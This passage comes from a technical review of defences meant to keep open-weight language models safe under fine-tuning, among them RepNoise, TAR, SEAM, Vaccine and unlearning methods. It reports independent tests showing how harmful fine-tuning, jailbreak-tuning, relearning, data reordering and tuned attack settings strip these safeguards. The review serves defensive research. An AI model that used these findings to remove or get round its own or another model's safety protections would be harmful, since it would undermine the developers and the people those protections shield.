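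The fifteen defences use four forms of training objective, which Zloczower and colleagues call templates. All four start from an alignment loss $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\mathcal L_s+\mathcal L_c$. The safety term $\mathcal L_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the capability term $\mathcal L_c$ is low when the model performs well on ordinary tasks. The harmful loss $\mathcal L_h$ is the prediction loss on harmful answers. An attacker wants to lower $\mathcal L_h$ without raising $\mathcal L_c$.

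### Stability under bounded changes

The first template prepares the model for the worst change $\delta$ in some limited set $\Delta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\lambda\,\mathcal L_c(\theta)+\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)\Big].$$

Fan and colleagues' sharpness-aware unlearning has this form. The safety term is a forget loss, and the set consists of weight changes of length at most $\rho$.

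Vaccine (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its weights. It trains on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Each training step computes the gradient $g$ of the refusal loss with respect to the activations, then adds $\rho\,g/\|g\|$ to them, which is to first order the most damaging perturbation of length $\rho$. The step then updates the weights so that the model refuses despite the perturbation. A later variant, T-Vaccine, perturbs only some layers, selected by the size of their gradients on harmful data.

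Both methods assume that future fine-tuning will change the weights or activations by a limited amount. For weights, we can estimate how restrictive this assumption is. Adam, a standard optimizer, moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate on its first step. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a model with seven billion weights moves a distance of about 1.7 in one step of full fine-tuning. Even a perfect solution for $\rho=1$ would not cover that step. Protection can last longer in practice, because most of the step's length probably lies in directions that matter little for safety. But the objective places no constraint on what happens outside the set, so the obvious ways to defeat the protection are long training runs and high learning rates.

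### Removing harmful features

The second template tries to leave the attacker with nothing useful to build on:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\alpha\,R_{\text{purge}}(\theta;\mathcal D_h)-\beta\,\mathcal L_h(\theta).$$

The term $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalizes useful structure in the activations on harmful data $\mathcal D_h$. The best-known example is RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024). One term in RepNoise pushes the activations on harmful answers towards random Gaussian noise at every layer. A second raises the loss on those answers, and uses the logarithm of that loss because the loss could otherwise grow until it dominated training. A third preserves performance on harmless data.

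In 2024, Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it for one pass on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. A classifier then scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores for attacks with 1,000 or 10,000 examples at two learning rates.

| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 at 0.00003 | 10,000 at 0.00003 | 1,000 at 0.00008 | 10,000 at 0.00008 |
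|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine ($\rho=1$) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The noise term accounted for most of the difference. The result does not depend on the defence and the attack using the same examples, as they did in this table. When Rosati and colleagues withheld one type of harm from the defence and used it in the attack, scores stayed at or below 0.14, compared with 0.74 or more for the undefended model at the two higher learning rates.

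The defence only slightly reduced the model's general ability. MMLU accuracy fell from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless text-conversion tasks as well as the original. But it also became more cautious, fully complying with 71% of safe questions that merely sound dangerous, down from 88%.

Rosati and colleagues also reported that attacks with 10,000 examples succeeded at a learning rate of 0.0003, and that some succeeded at 0.00008 when training lasted two passes. Results depended on the random seed used to build the defence. The model withstood three passes at 0.00008 with one seed but failed after one pass with another.

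RepNoise was most sensitive to the source of the attacker's data. After 25 passes over 100 BeaverTails examples, the model defended with BeaverTails scored 0.06. The same attack with 100 examples from HEx-PHI, another set of harmful questions, raised the score to 0.74. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence lowered it to 0.01. The method therefore depends on the developer having examples from the same source as the attacker's, or a very similar one.

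Ordinary fine-tuning also increased harmfulness, and did so more in the RepNoise model than in the undefended one. After training on the full Alpaca dataset, the undefended model's harmfulness rose from 1.02 to 1.68 on a five-point scale, while the RepNoise model's rose from 1.16 to 2.13. The paper describes this as a successful defence because the final score is still fairly low. This experiment used different loss weights from the main one, so it may not represent the best version of RepNoise.

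It is also unclear whether the method works by removing information. Rosati and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless inputs using the model's activations. With the settings from the main experiment, RepNoise lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 0.003 on average. The activations might still have lost information needed to write harmful answers, which this test doesn't measure. According to the paper's theorem, minimizing the information activations carry about harmful inputs also minimizes the probability of reaching harmful weights. However, the proof uses a simplified formula for that probability, and the 2026 example of a model that recovers from zero information in one step rules out a general guarantee of this kind.

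### Looking ahead to a simulated attack

The third template carries out an attack during training and penalizes the result:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\mathrm{SimAttack}(\theta;\mathcal D_h).$$

The simplest versions simulate a single fine-tuning step. Booster penalizes how much a simulated harmful step lowers the harmful loss. For a step of length $s$ along the gradient, this amount is approximately $s\,\|\nabla\mathcal L_h(\theta)\|$, so Booster flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. CTRAP uses the same simulation to train the model to collapse after the harmful step, outputting a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue, in the hope that real attacks will trigger the same collapse. An attack that takes many steps can move the weights out of the region where either method has controlled the model's behaviour.

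Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, looked much further ahead with a method called TAR. They first applied an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this moved the activations on hazardous text towards fixed random vectors. They then repeated the following loop 750 times:

1. Sample an attack, which consists of a dataset and a learning rate.
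2. Starting from the current weights $\theta$, fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps and keep some of the intermediate weights.
3. Measure a tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}$ at those weights, using a separate batch of hazardous text.
4. Average the gradients of that loss to get $g_{\text{TR}}$, then discard the attacked copy.
5. Compute a second gradient, $g_{\text{retain}}$, that preserves general ability, and update the original weights:

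$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,g_{\text{TR}}+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,g_{\text{retain}}\big).$$

The retain loss combines ordinary text prediction with a penalty for changing the model's activations on harmless text from what they were before the loop.

The choice of $\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}$ was important. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to have a high prediction loss after the attack, the loss rose sharply during the first few attack steps and then fell quickly, so the defence obstructed only the start of the attack. They had more success maximizing the *entropy* of the predictions, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. With this objective, the simulated attacker made little progress at any of the 64 steps.

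Step 4 uses an approximate gradient. The exact gradient would account for how changing the original weights alters the rest of the attack, but computing it for a large model takes too much memory and time. TAR instead applies the gradient from the attacked weights directly to the original ones. Suppose each attack step undoes 5% of what remains of the defender's change in some direction. After 64 steps, only $0.95^{64}$, or about 3.8%, of the change remains, but the approximate gradient is calculated as if all of it had survived. Training can therefore produce changes that a real attack would erase. Tamirisa and colleagues justify the approximation by its results rather than by a bound on its error.

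TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 attacks on its biology safeguard and 24 each on its chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards. Each attack lasted 500 steps and was run with three random seeds. The table compares TAR with RMU. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Area and defence | General ability (MMLU) | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, none | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
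| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, none | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, none | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR kept most of the knowledge from returning, but general ability fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The developer can adjust this trade-off by changing $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$. In biology, lowering it from 4 to 1 raised MMLU accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised WMDP accuracy after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%.

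An average is a weak summary of resistance because an attacker needs only one successful method. An average of 35.2% could mean that every attack recovered a little, or that about six of the 26 recovered everything and the rest nothing. Tamirisa and colleagues report scores close to chance for nearly all attacks, with weaker protection against LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates. The attacks also had limited variety, since twenty used a hazardous biology dataset that TAR had trained on and only two used hazardous text from a new source.

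### Hundreds of steps or thousands

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues first claimed in the abstract of the TAR paper that the safeguards lasted for thousands of fine-tuning steps. They changed this to hundreds in the conference version (2025), which is the figure the experiments support.

The original tests did not shuffle the attacker's data as intended. Tamirisa and colleagues had set different random seeds, but the software library replaced them with a default value, so the defence was tested on data orders it had encountered in training. After fixing this, they ran five 1,000-step attacks with different orders. The loss stayed high for 500 steps in all five, then varied widely between runs. Some 1,000-step attacks still failed, but this does not establish resistance to attacks of that length.

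The first release also had a weakness that attackers could exploit through prompts alone, because the supposedly harmless text used to preserve general ability contained a lot of hazardous material. Tamirisa and colleagues no longer observed this weakness after cleaning the data and retraining.

Even 500 steps is nearly eight times the length of the simulated attacks, so the defence lasted beyond the attack length used in training. Among simulations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer ones gave longer protection. But longer simulations require more computing power, and an attacker can choose the length of the real fine-tuning run after release.

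### What TAR's simulations miss

TAR relies on real attacks resembling the simulated ones in data, learning rate and training method. For example, an earlier version failed against attacks that combined a period of harmless training with one on hazardous biology. Tamirisa and colleagues then added a similar 64-step attack to the simulations.

| Simulated attacks | WMDP after mixed attacks | WMDP after all 26 attacks |
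|---|---|---|
| Without the mixed attack | 58.7% | 44.9% |
| With the mixed attack | 29.7% | 35.2% |

The researchers present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time. It also suggests that the defence may resist untested combinations poorly, because the earlier version had trained on hazardous biology but still failed when the attacker mixed in harmless text.

TAR allowed some harmless fine-tuning. Training the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This run used a learning rate of 0.000002, a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated biology attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that training on user data that accidentally include hazardous text may badly damage the model's general ability. In such cases TAR behaves more like a self-destruction defence, although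 it aims to block learning.

TAR worked much less well for refusal. The simulated attacker trained on harmful answers, and the tamper-resistance loss trained the model to still prefer refusals after the attack. Refusal became slightly more durable. After real attacks, jailbreak prompts worked on the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original model. But the released model was easier to misuse before any fine-tuning, when jailbreak prompts worked 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original. Its conversation score was also lower, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1.

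### Coupling harmful learning to loss of ability

The fourth template adds a term that links the attacker's progress to damage elsewhere:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{couple}}(\theta;\mathcal D_h,\mathcal D_c)+\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal D_c$ contains ordinary tasks. SDD creates the link through its training data. It teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, such as a recipe in reply to a question about explosives. Training the model to give relevant harmful answers should then disrupt its ability to follow instructions in general. This assumes that the two abilities are hard to separate, and an attacker who adds ordinary instructions and answers might keep the second while restoring the first.

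SEAM, developed by Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, creates the link through gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary tasks. SEAM adds their cosine similarity to the training loss, which pushes the two gradients to point in opposite directions. A harmful training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the loss on ordinary tasks by approximately

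$$-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b=-\eta\cos(g_a,g_b)\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|.$$

When the cosine between the gradients is negative, a harmful fine-tuning step raises the loss on ordinary tasks. If the gradients have lengths 2 and 3, their cosine is −0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, one such step raises that loss by about 0.03. A second term in SEAM's objective raises the loss on harmful tasks before release, so that the attacker has to take more of these steps. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

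Minimizing the cosine requires second derivatives, and a matrix of them for seven billion weights would be far too large to store. SEAM only needs the product of each such matrix $H$ with a vector $v$. It estimates this from the change in the gradient after a small move of size $\epsilon$:

$$Hv\approx\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon v)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$. This bounds the error in the calculation but doesn't imply that the defence will survive an attack. The gradient term roughly tripled training time.

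In one experiment, Wang and colleagues built the defence for Llama-2-7B using seven categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. The table shows the harmfulness of the answers and average accuracy on four general tests.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 11.7% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
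| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 26.6% |

At the higher rates, the model lost much of its general ability, as intended. At the lowest rate, the SEAM model met Wang and colleagues' definition of a compromised model, which is harmfulness above 10% while ability stays above 30%. It was still much less harmful than the undefended model.

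SEAM had little effect on ability before an attack, with average accuracy falling from 51.6% to 50.8%. After fine-tuning, accuracy was about the same on two classification tasks and slightly lower on school mathematics (17.3% compared with 18.8%). SEAM therefore comes closer to the trainability condition than TAR does to the stability condition. But the default attack on SEAM was much smaller, processing 1,000 examples (250 steps of four) compared with 32,000 in each of TAR's standard attacks.

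SEAM's gradient term assumes that the attacker follows only the harmful gradient. Suppose the gradients of the harmful and general-ability losses each have length 1, their cosine is −0.5, and the attacker trains on the sum of the two losses. Each loss then falls by $0.5\eta$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gradient term halves the attacker's speed but no longer damages general ability. To block all progress on the sum, the developer would have to keep the cosine at exactly −1 throughout the attack.

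Wang and colleagues tested one version of this idea by mixing BeaverTails examples into Alpaca. When harmful examples made up 20% of the data, the SEAM model's general ability was unchanged and its harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The extra distance created by raising the harmful loss may explain some of this resistance. They also report that SEAM withstood an attack with an added loss on ordinary tasks, but they leave to future work stronger attacks designed to preserve the model's ability.

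### Sampling attacks and sampling tasks

Training with an invariance penalty also uses only a small sample of possible future fine-tuning. ILU's default version uses one harmless dataset, while TAR's biology defence samples six harmful attacks and simulates each for 64 steps. Neither method comes with a proof that protection extends to fine-tuning outside its sample.

TAR's advantage is that, after training has changed the weights, it measures the property the developer wants to keep. It can therefore detect damage that develops during an attack even when the first gradient looks harmless, as in the curvature argument of Springer and colleagues. In the Llama experiments, ILU matched TAR during benign fine-tuning with far less training time.

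Developers could combine the two approaches by simulating harmless fine-tuning and then measuring the safety property. TAR already does part of this in chemistry and cybersecurity, where some of its simulated runs train only on harmless text. To protect refusals from accidental damage, a developer could simulate training on mathematics, news and general instructions, then penalize any fall in the probability of refusing.

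Such a method would still cover only part of what users do. TAR's six biology simulations combine three data arrangements with two learning rates, and all use the same optimizer, batch size and number of steps. Allowing three optimizers, three batch sizes and a choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning would raise the number of combinations from 6 to 108, before adding any new data. Sampling can cover all 108 over many training steps, but the objective minimizes the average loss, which may still be low if 107 combinations leave the model safe and one removes the safety property. The guarantee defined at the start requires safety under every procedure in the class, so the developer would need to find the worst combination and train against it.

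## Independent tests of whether defences last

RepNoise, TAR and SEAM were first tested against attacks that their developers chose. Other researchers have since repeated some of those attacks, searched for stronger ones and trained for longer. Few defences kept the protection their developers had reported.

### Repeating the original attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first tested the released RepNoise model by changing only the order of the fine-tuning data. They kept the developers' own code, data, settings and harmfulness scorer. The original code always presented the examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. They reproduced the published scores with that order, but when they tried five random orders, the worst run at two of the three learning rates left the RepNoise model almost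 as harmful as the undefended Llama-2 model after the same attack.

TAR gave a similar result. Its developers reported that two of three attacks on the biology model failed completely and that the third restored WMDP accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. The published figures all fell within the range of these runs, which suggests that the developers' results were real but too few to show how much they varied.

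An attacker can repeat a fine-tuning run and keep the best model. If one run succeeds 30% of the time, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one success. Most single tests would show such a defence working, even though it would barely hinder an attacker who could spend an afternoon on it.

Training software also mattered. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training programs with a widely used public one, RepNoise did no better than the undefended model, and attacks on TAR succeeded more consistently. They found that TAR's gradients were extremely large in the first few steps of some attacks, and suspect that the resulting weight changes broke the model before it could relearn anything. If so, part of TAR's protection came from numerical instability that appeared only under some training settings. SpecDef produces such instability on purpose.

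### Recovery from harmless data, and hidden costs

Two defences built to withstand deliberate attacks also failed under benign fine-tuning that an ordinary user might do. Training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model only on the data its developers had used to preserve ordinary knowledge restored most of its WMDP accuracy. Qi and colleagues conclude that neither method had removed the information. That assumes the harmless data contained none of it, which is easier to check for 100 examples than for a large collection of text.

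They also measured abilities that the original tests had left out. The table compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the second release of its TAR version.

| Test | Original model | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

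The fall in MMLU scores matches what TAR's developers reported, but the collapse in mathematics would be hard to predict from it. Protecting one safety property also weakened another, the model's refusal of harmful requests.

TAR's first release scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions, but above 45% when the testers used a chat format. The second release fixed this prompt weakness, but it often answered harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. The perplexity of its answers to such questions, measured with a separate language model, was 16.4, compared with 3.8 for the original model and 5.0 for the first release.

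### Searching for the strongest attack

Qi's team studied two defences in depth. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) applied one standard test of refusal to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including several with published defences. Of the nine kinds of tampering it used, two fine-tune the model on harmless data, three openly train it to be harmful, and three hide a little harmful material among harmless examples. The ninth alters the model's internal activations without changing its weights.

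For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings. The reported result is the highest harmfulness score among settings that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. This harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, an automatic scoring method that gives 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a specific, convincing answer to a harmful request.

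The capability limit excludes broken models that only seem dangerous. Without it, the search selected an attack that cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The limit is approximate because Hossain and colleagues used only 140 questions, which gives a score of 45% a standard error of about four points.

One of the covert methods, a form of *jailbreak-tuning*, produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Openly harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA. The other three harmful methods that change weights averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. Training on harmless data also raised harmfulness, with little loss of ability.

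The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious attacks, and their worst scores were 0.86 to 0.90. Instruction training made no consistent difference, with slightly lower scores in the Qwen3 family and slightly higher ones in the Llama family. Size didn't protect the larger models in a smaller trial, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning.

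Contrastive representation learning (CRL), a published defence that works on the model's internal activations, gave no protection against malicious attacks. It scored 0.85, the same as the undefended Llama model. It helped modestly under benign fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with the undefended model's 0.35. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. TAR lost some marks because it often failed to answer with a letter, but more lenient marking raised its score only to 24%.

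On a second StrongREJECT scorer, TAR averaged 0.41 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Both scorers take the quality of the answer into account, so TAR's lower score may partly reflect poor answers caused by its large loss of ability, rather than protection.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves on each of three models, using the original developers' recommended settings. Four, including Booster, SDD and CRL, ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The remaining two defences, T-Vaccine and a data-curation method called CTRL, cut MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models to between 7% and 9%, and even these models became harmful after an attack. The CTRL result may be due to the data or settings, since plain fine-tuning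 on the same data mixture did just as badly.

Some of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, so the researchers also tried a short attack with little harmful data and tuned two defences against it. On Qwen3-8B, tuning lowered Booster's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the score of a version of TAR from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every version, tuned or untuned, scored at least 0.82. A developer who tested only the weak attack could have correctly reported that Booster succeeded against it.

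Three of the benchmark's authors had helped develop some of the defences it tests, so it isn't independent of those defences. One of them is CRL, and the benchmark shows no sign of bias towards it.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues kept their attack simple and varied how long it ran, which ruled out the objection that a search over 40 settings will eventually find something that breaks any defence. They applied each of six defences to four models and trained every defended model on the same harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions. They trained and tested the undefended models in the same way.

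All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. The count alone is weak evidence against the defences, because the smallest increase was only 0.022 and three passes over harmful answers would probably have some effect on any model. Comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the choice of defence made practically no difference after the full attack. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

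Results on other models varied more. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate, with general ability scored from 0 to 1.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr-7B, CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3-8B, VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr-7B, VAA | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

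The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training destroy a model's general ability, but the attack reduced that ability by only 0.07. Qwen3 defended with VAA ended with an ability score close to that expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it would be of little use to an attacker.

The exception is VAA on Zephyr. VAA gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily in a trial attack. The defended Zephyr's harmfulness never went above 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. But it started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. If guessing scores about 0.25, the defence had already removed more than half of the model's margin over guessing. On Llama-3.1, VAA ended almost level with no defence, so the protection didn't carry over to that model.

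Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed, one attack dataset and one training objective. They tested six of the fifteen defences in their survey, none of which works by removing harmful features as RepNoise does. They had adapted one of the six, sharpness-aware unlearning, from removing biology knowledge to preserving refusals. They chose the settings of four defences using the same ability questions that appear in the results. Differences between individual runs therefore deserve little weight. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, especially because the attack was not designed to exploit how any particular defence works.

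### Ten defences against relearning

Unlearning could fail differently from refusal, and the broadest comparison for unlearning is in the February 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues that introduced SpecDef. They tested ten earlier defences by training each model on hazardous biology at up to five learning rates, with three random seeds. They counted the training steps until accuracy on WMDP passed 60%, stopping at 510 steps. Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise, one of the defences that failed.

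| Defence | WMDP before attack | Lowest learning rate | Fewest steps to 60% at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 steps | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached, ended at 55.8% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached, ended at 46.8% | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached, ended at 50.6% | 40 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | Not reached, ended at 45.6% | 43 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached, ended at 30.7% | 66 |
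| Filtered training data | 40.8% | Not tested | 126 |

The other four methods needed between 20 and 50 steps at their fastest. The last row shows a separate model whose developers removed dangerous texts before training, so the undefended Llama model isn't an exact comparison for it.

At the lowest learning rate, TAR gained less than two points in 510 steps, so someone who tested only that rate would have concluded that it was nearly immune. At the next rate up, it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps. The right-hand column matters most because an attacker can choose the learning rate.

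The comparison also weakens the case for flatness. In small relearning attacks run by its developers, SAM clearly slowed how quickly a model unlearned with NPO regained knowledge. In this comparison, SAM delayed the fastest recovery by three steps. That difference could easily be noise, because Rosati and colleagues seem to have checked progress only every ten steps. If ILU works mainly by flattening the forget loss, its protection against deliberate relearning may be equally short.

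The test makes the defences look slightly better than they are because its 60% target is well above the undefended model's 48.2%. A defended model would normally return to that original level before the recorded step.

### How much delay, and what it is worth

Defenders can reply that nobody should expect a model to resist for ever, and that delay has value. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) make this argument in *TamperTest* against tests that measure safety only at the start and end of an attack. A model that holds out for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish with the same score. Suppose the safety score falls from 0.75 to 0.35 when each model fails in a 500-step attack. The average score over the attack is then 0.67 for the first model and 0.39 for the second, while a test at the end gives both 0.35.

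Their measure multiplies safety (one minus accuracy on WMDP biology questions) by general ability at each checkpoint and averages the product over the attack. TAR came last of eleven models, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Latent adversarial training scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended model from a slightly later Llama release, but that difference is too small to be meaningful with 100 questions per test.

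TAR's high average safety of 0.917 corresponds to about 8% correct answers, where guessing would give 25%. The model was probably failing to answer in the required form, as it often did in TamperBench. A small Microsoft model with no special defence got the top score of 0.358. A model can do well on this measure by being generally capable, whether or not it resists tampering, so the measure doesn't isolate delay.

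Rosati and colleagues found that, at the fastest learning rate for each model, TAR took about 56 more training steps to break than an undefended model. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about nine extra minutes. Zloczower and colleagues tested defences of refusal and found that most defended models became more harmful during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as undefended ones. According to a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred.

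A count of training steps leaves out the effort of finding an attack that works. If an attacker needs 40 trial runs, all of them add to the total effort, so a defence that can be broken only with unusual settings could raise that total a good deal even if the final run is short. But later attackers can skip the search if the first one shares the settings or the altered weights.

Delay is more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Someone fine-tuning a model to sort news articles stops once it sorts them well, so a defence that lasts a little longer than such jobs would be enough. CRL's lower scores under benign fine-tuning are an example of this benefit. Qi and colleagues accept that protection against harmless changes would be real progress, provided developers say that this is what they offer.

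### What passing a test can support

One successful attack refutes a general claim of durability, but a failed attack is only weak evidence for it. If an attack fails five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. A developer would need 59 failures in a row to lower that limit to 5%, and even then the result would cover only the same attack with different random seeds. VAA's result on Zephyr comes from one seed at each learning rate, and the effect of a fourth pass through the data is unknown.

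Qi and colleagues suggest modelling claims about defences on the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives, and buyers can decide whether 15 minutes is enough. A comparable statement about a language model would give the permitted kinds of training, the largest budget tested and the lowest safety score from any run.

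The lowest score matters because an average can hide a reliable attack, as TAR's did. Attacks using LoRA largely defeated the defence, but they made up only two of the 28 attacks in the first version of the paper. Adding more variations of a failed attack would have improved the average without making the model safer.

Researchers broadly agree on the other requirements. Qi and colleagues ask for repeated runs with different seeds, attacks designed for the particular defence, and several measures of safety and usefulness. Zloczower and colleagues add that testers should measure harmfulness and ability throughout the attack, keep increasing its length, and run the same attack on an undefended model. Testers can use the search from TamperBench to choose settings without relying on the defender's guesses. Even a test that met all these conditions would miss some failures, because safeguards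 can also fail without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* examines this problem in three open-weight models.

None of these groups tested ILU. The evidence that an invariance penalty makes unlearning last still comes from its developers and their collaborators, who do not report how much results vary between runs. The evidence for RepNoise and TAR also came from their developers until Qi's team tested them with shuffled data. Repeating the benign fine-tuning of ILU models with new seeds, different training software and longer runs would take few resources and would show whether the reported forget quality of 0.65 is typical or due to luck.

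## Filtering and deleting knowledge before release

RepNoise and TAR failed even under harmless fine-tuning, probably because the models still contained the knowledge they were meant to lose. A developer can try to avoid this by preventing the model from ever learning it, or by deleting it completely from the weights before release.

### Absent knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as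 the English-only model.

Siddiqui and colleagues found the same contrast in image classifiers. Classifiers that had been made to forget certain examples recovered them after fine-tuning on the retained examples alone, but a classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at about 50% accuracy on them after the same fine-tuning.

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, explains the difference. Let $K$ be a fact the developer wants to withhold, and suppose that whoever fine-tunes the model chooses the settings without knowing $K$. The new weights then depend only on the released weights $\theta^*$, the dataset $D$ and choices unrelated to $K$, so

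$$I\big(K;\ \mathrm{FT}(\theta^*; D, A, T)\big)\ \le\ I\big(K;\ \theta^*, D\big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. If the released weights and the dataset together reveal nothing about $K$, the right side is zero and the fine-tuned model can only guess. This holds for every optimizer, learning rate and number of steps, and reparameterizing the model first makes no difference.

Suppression gives no such guarantee, because the weights still contain $K$. The right side is therefore positive, and training on almost anything might make the model output the fact. ILU and the other unlearning methods described so far start from a model that has already learned the material.

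The inequality is consistent with the theorems on information removal, because the attacker's data in those examples contain the answer. If an attacker has the right texts, filtering can only add the work of collecting and training on them. The word "together" is a further restriction, since a model that knows ordinary virology may be able to infer some of what a filter removed.

### Filtering at the scale of a real language model

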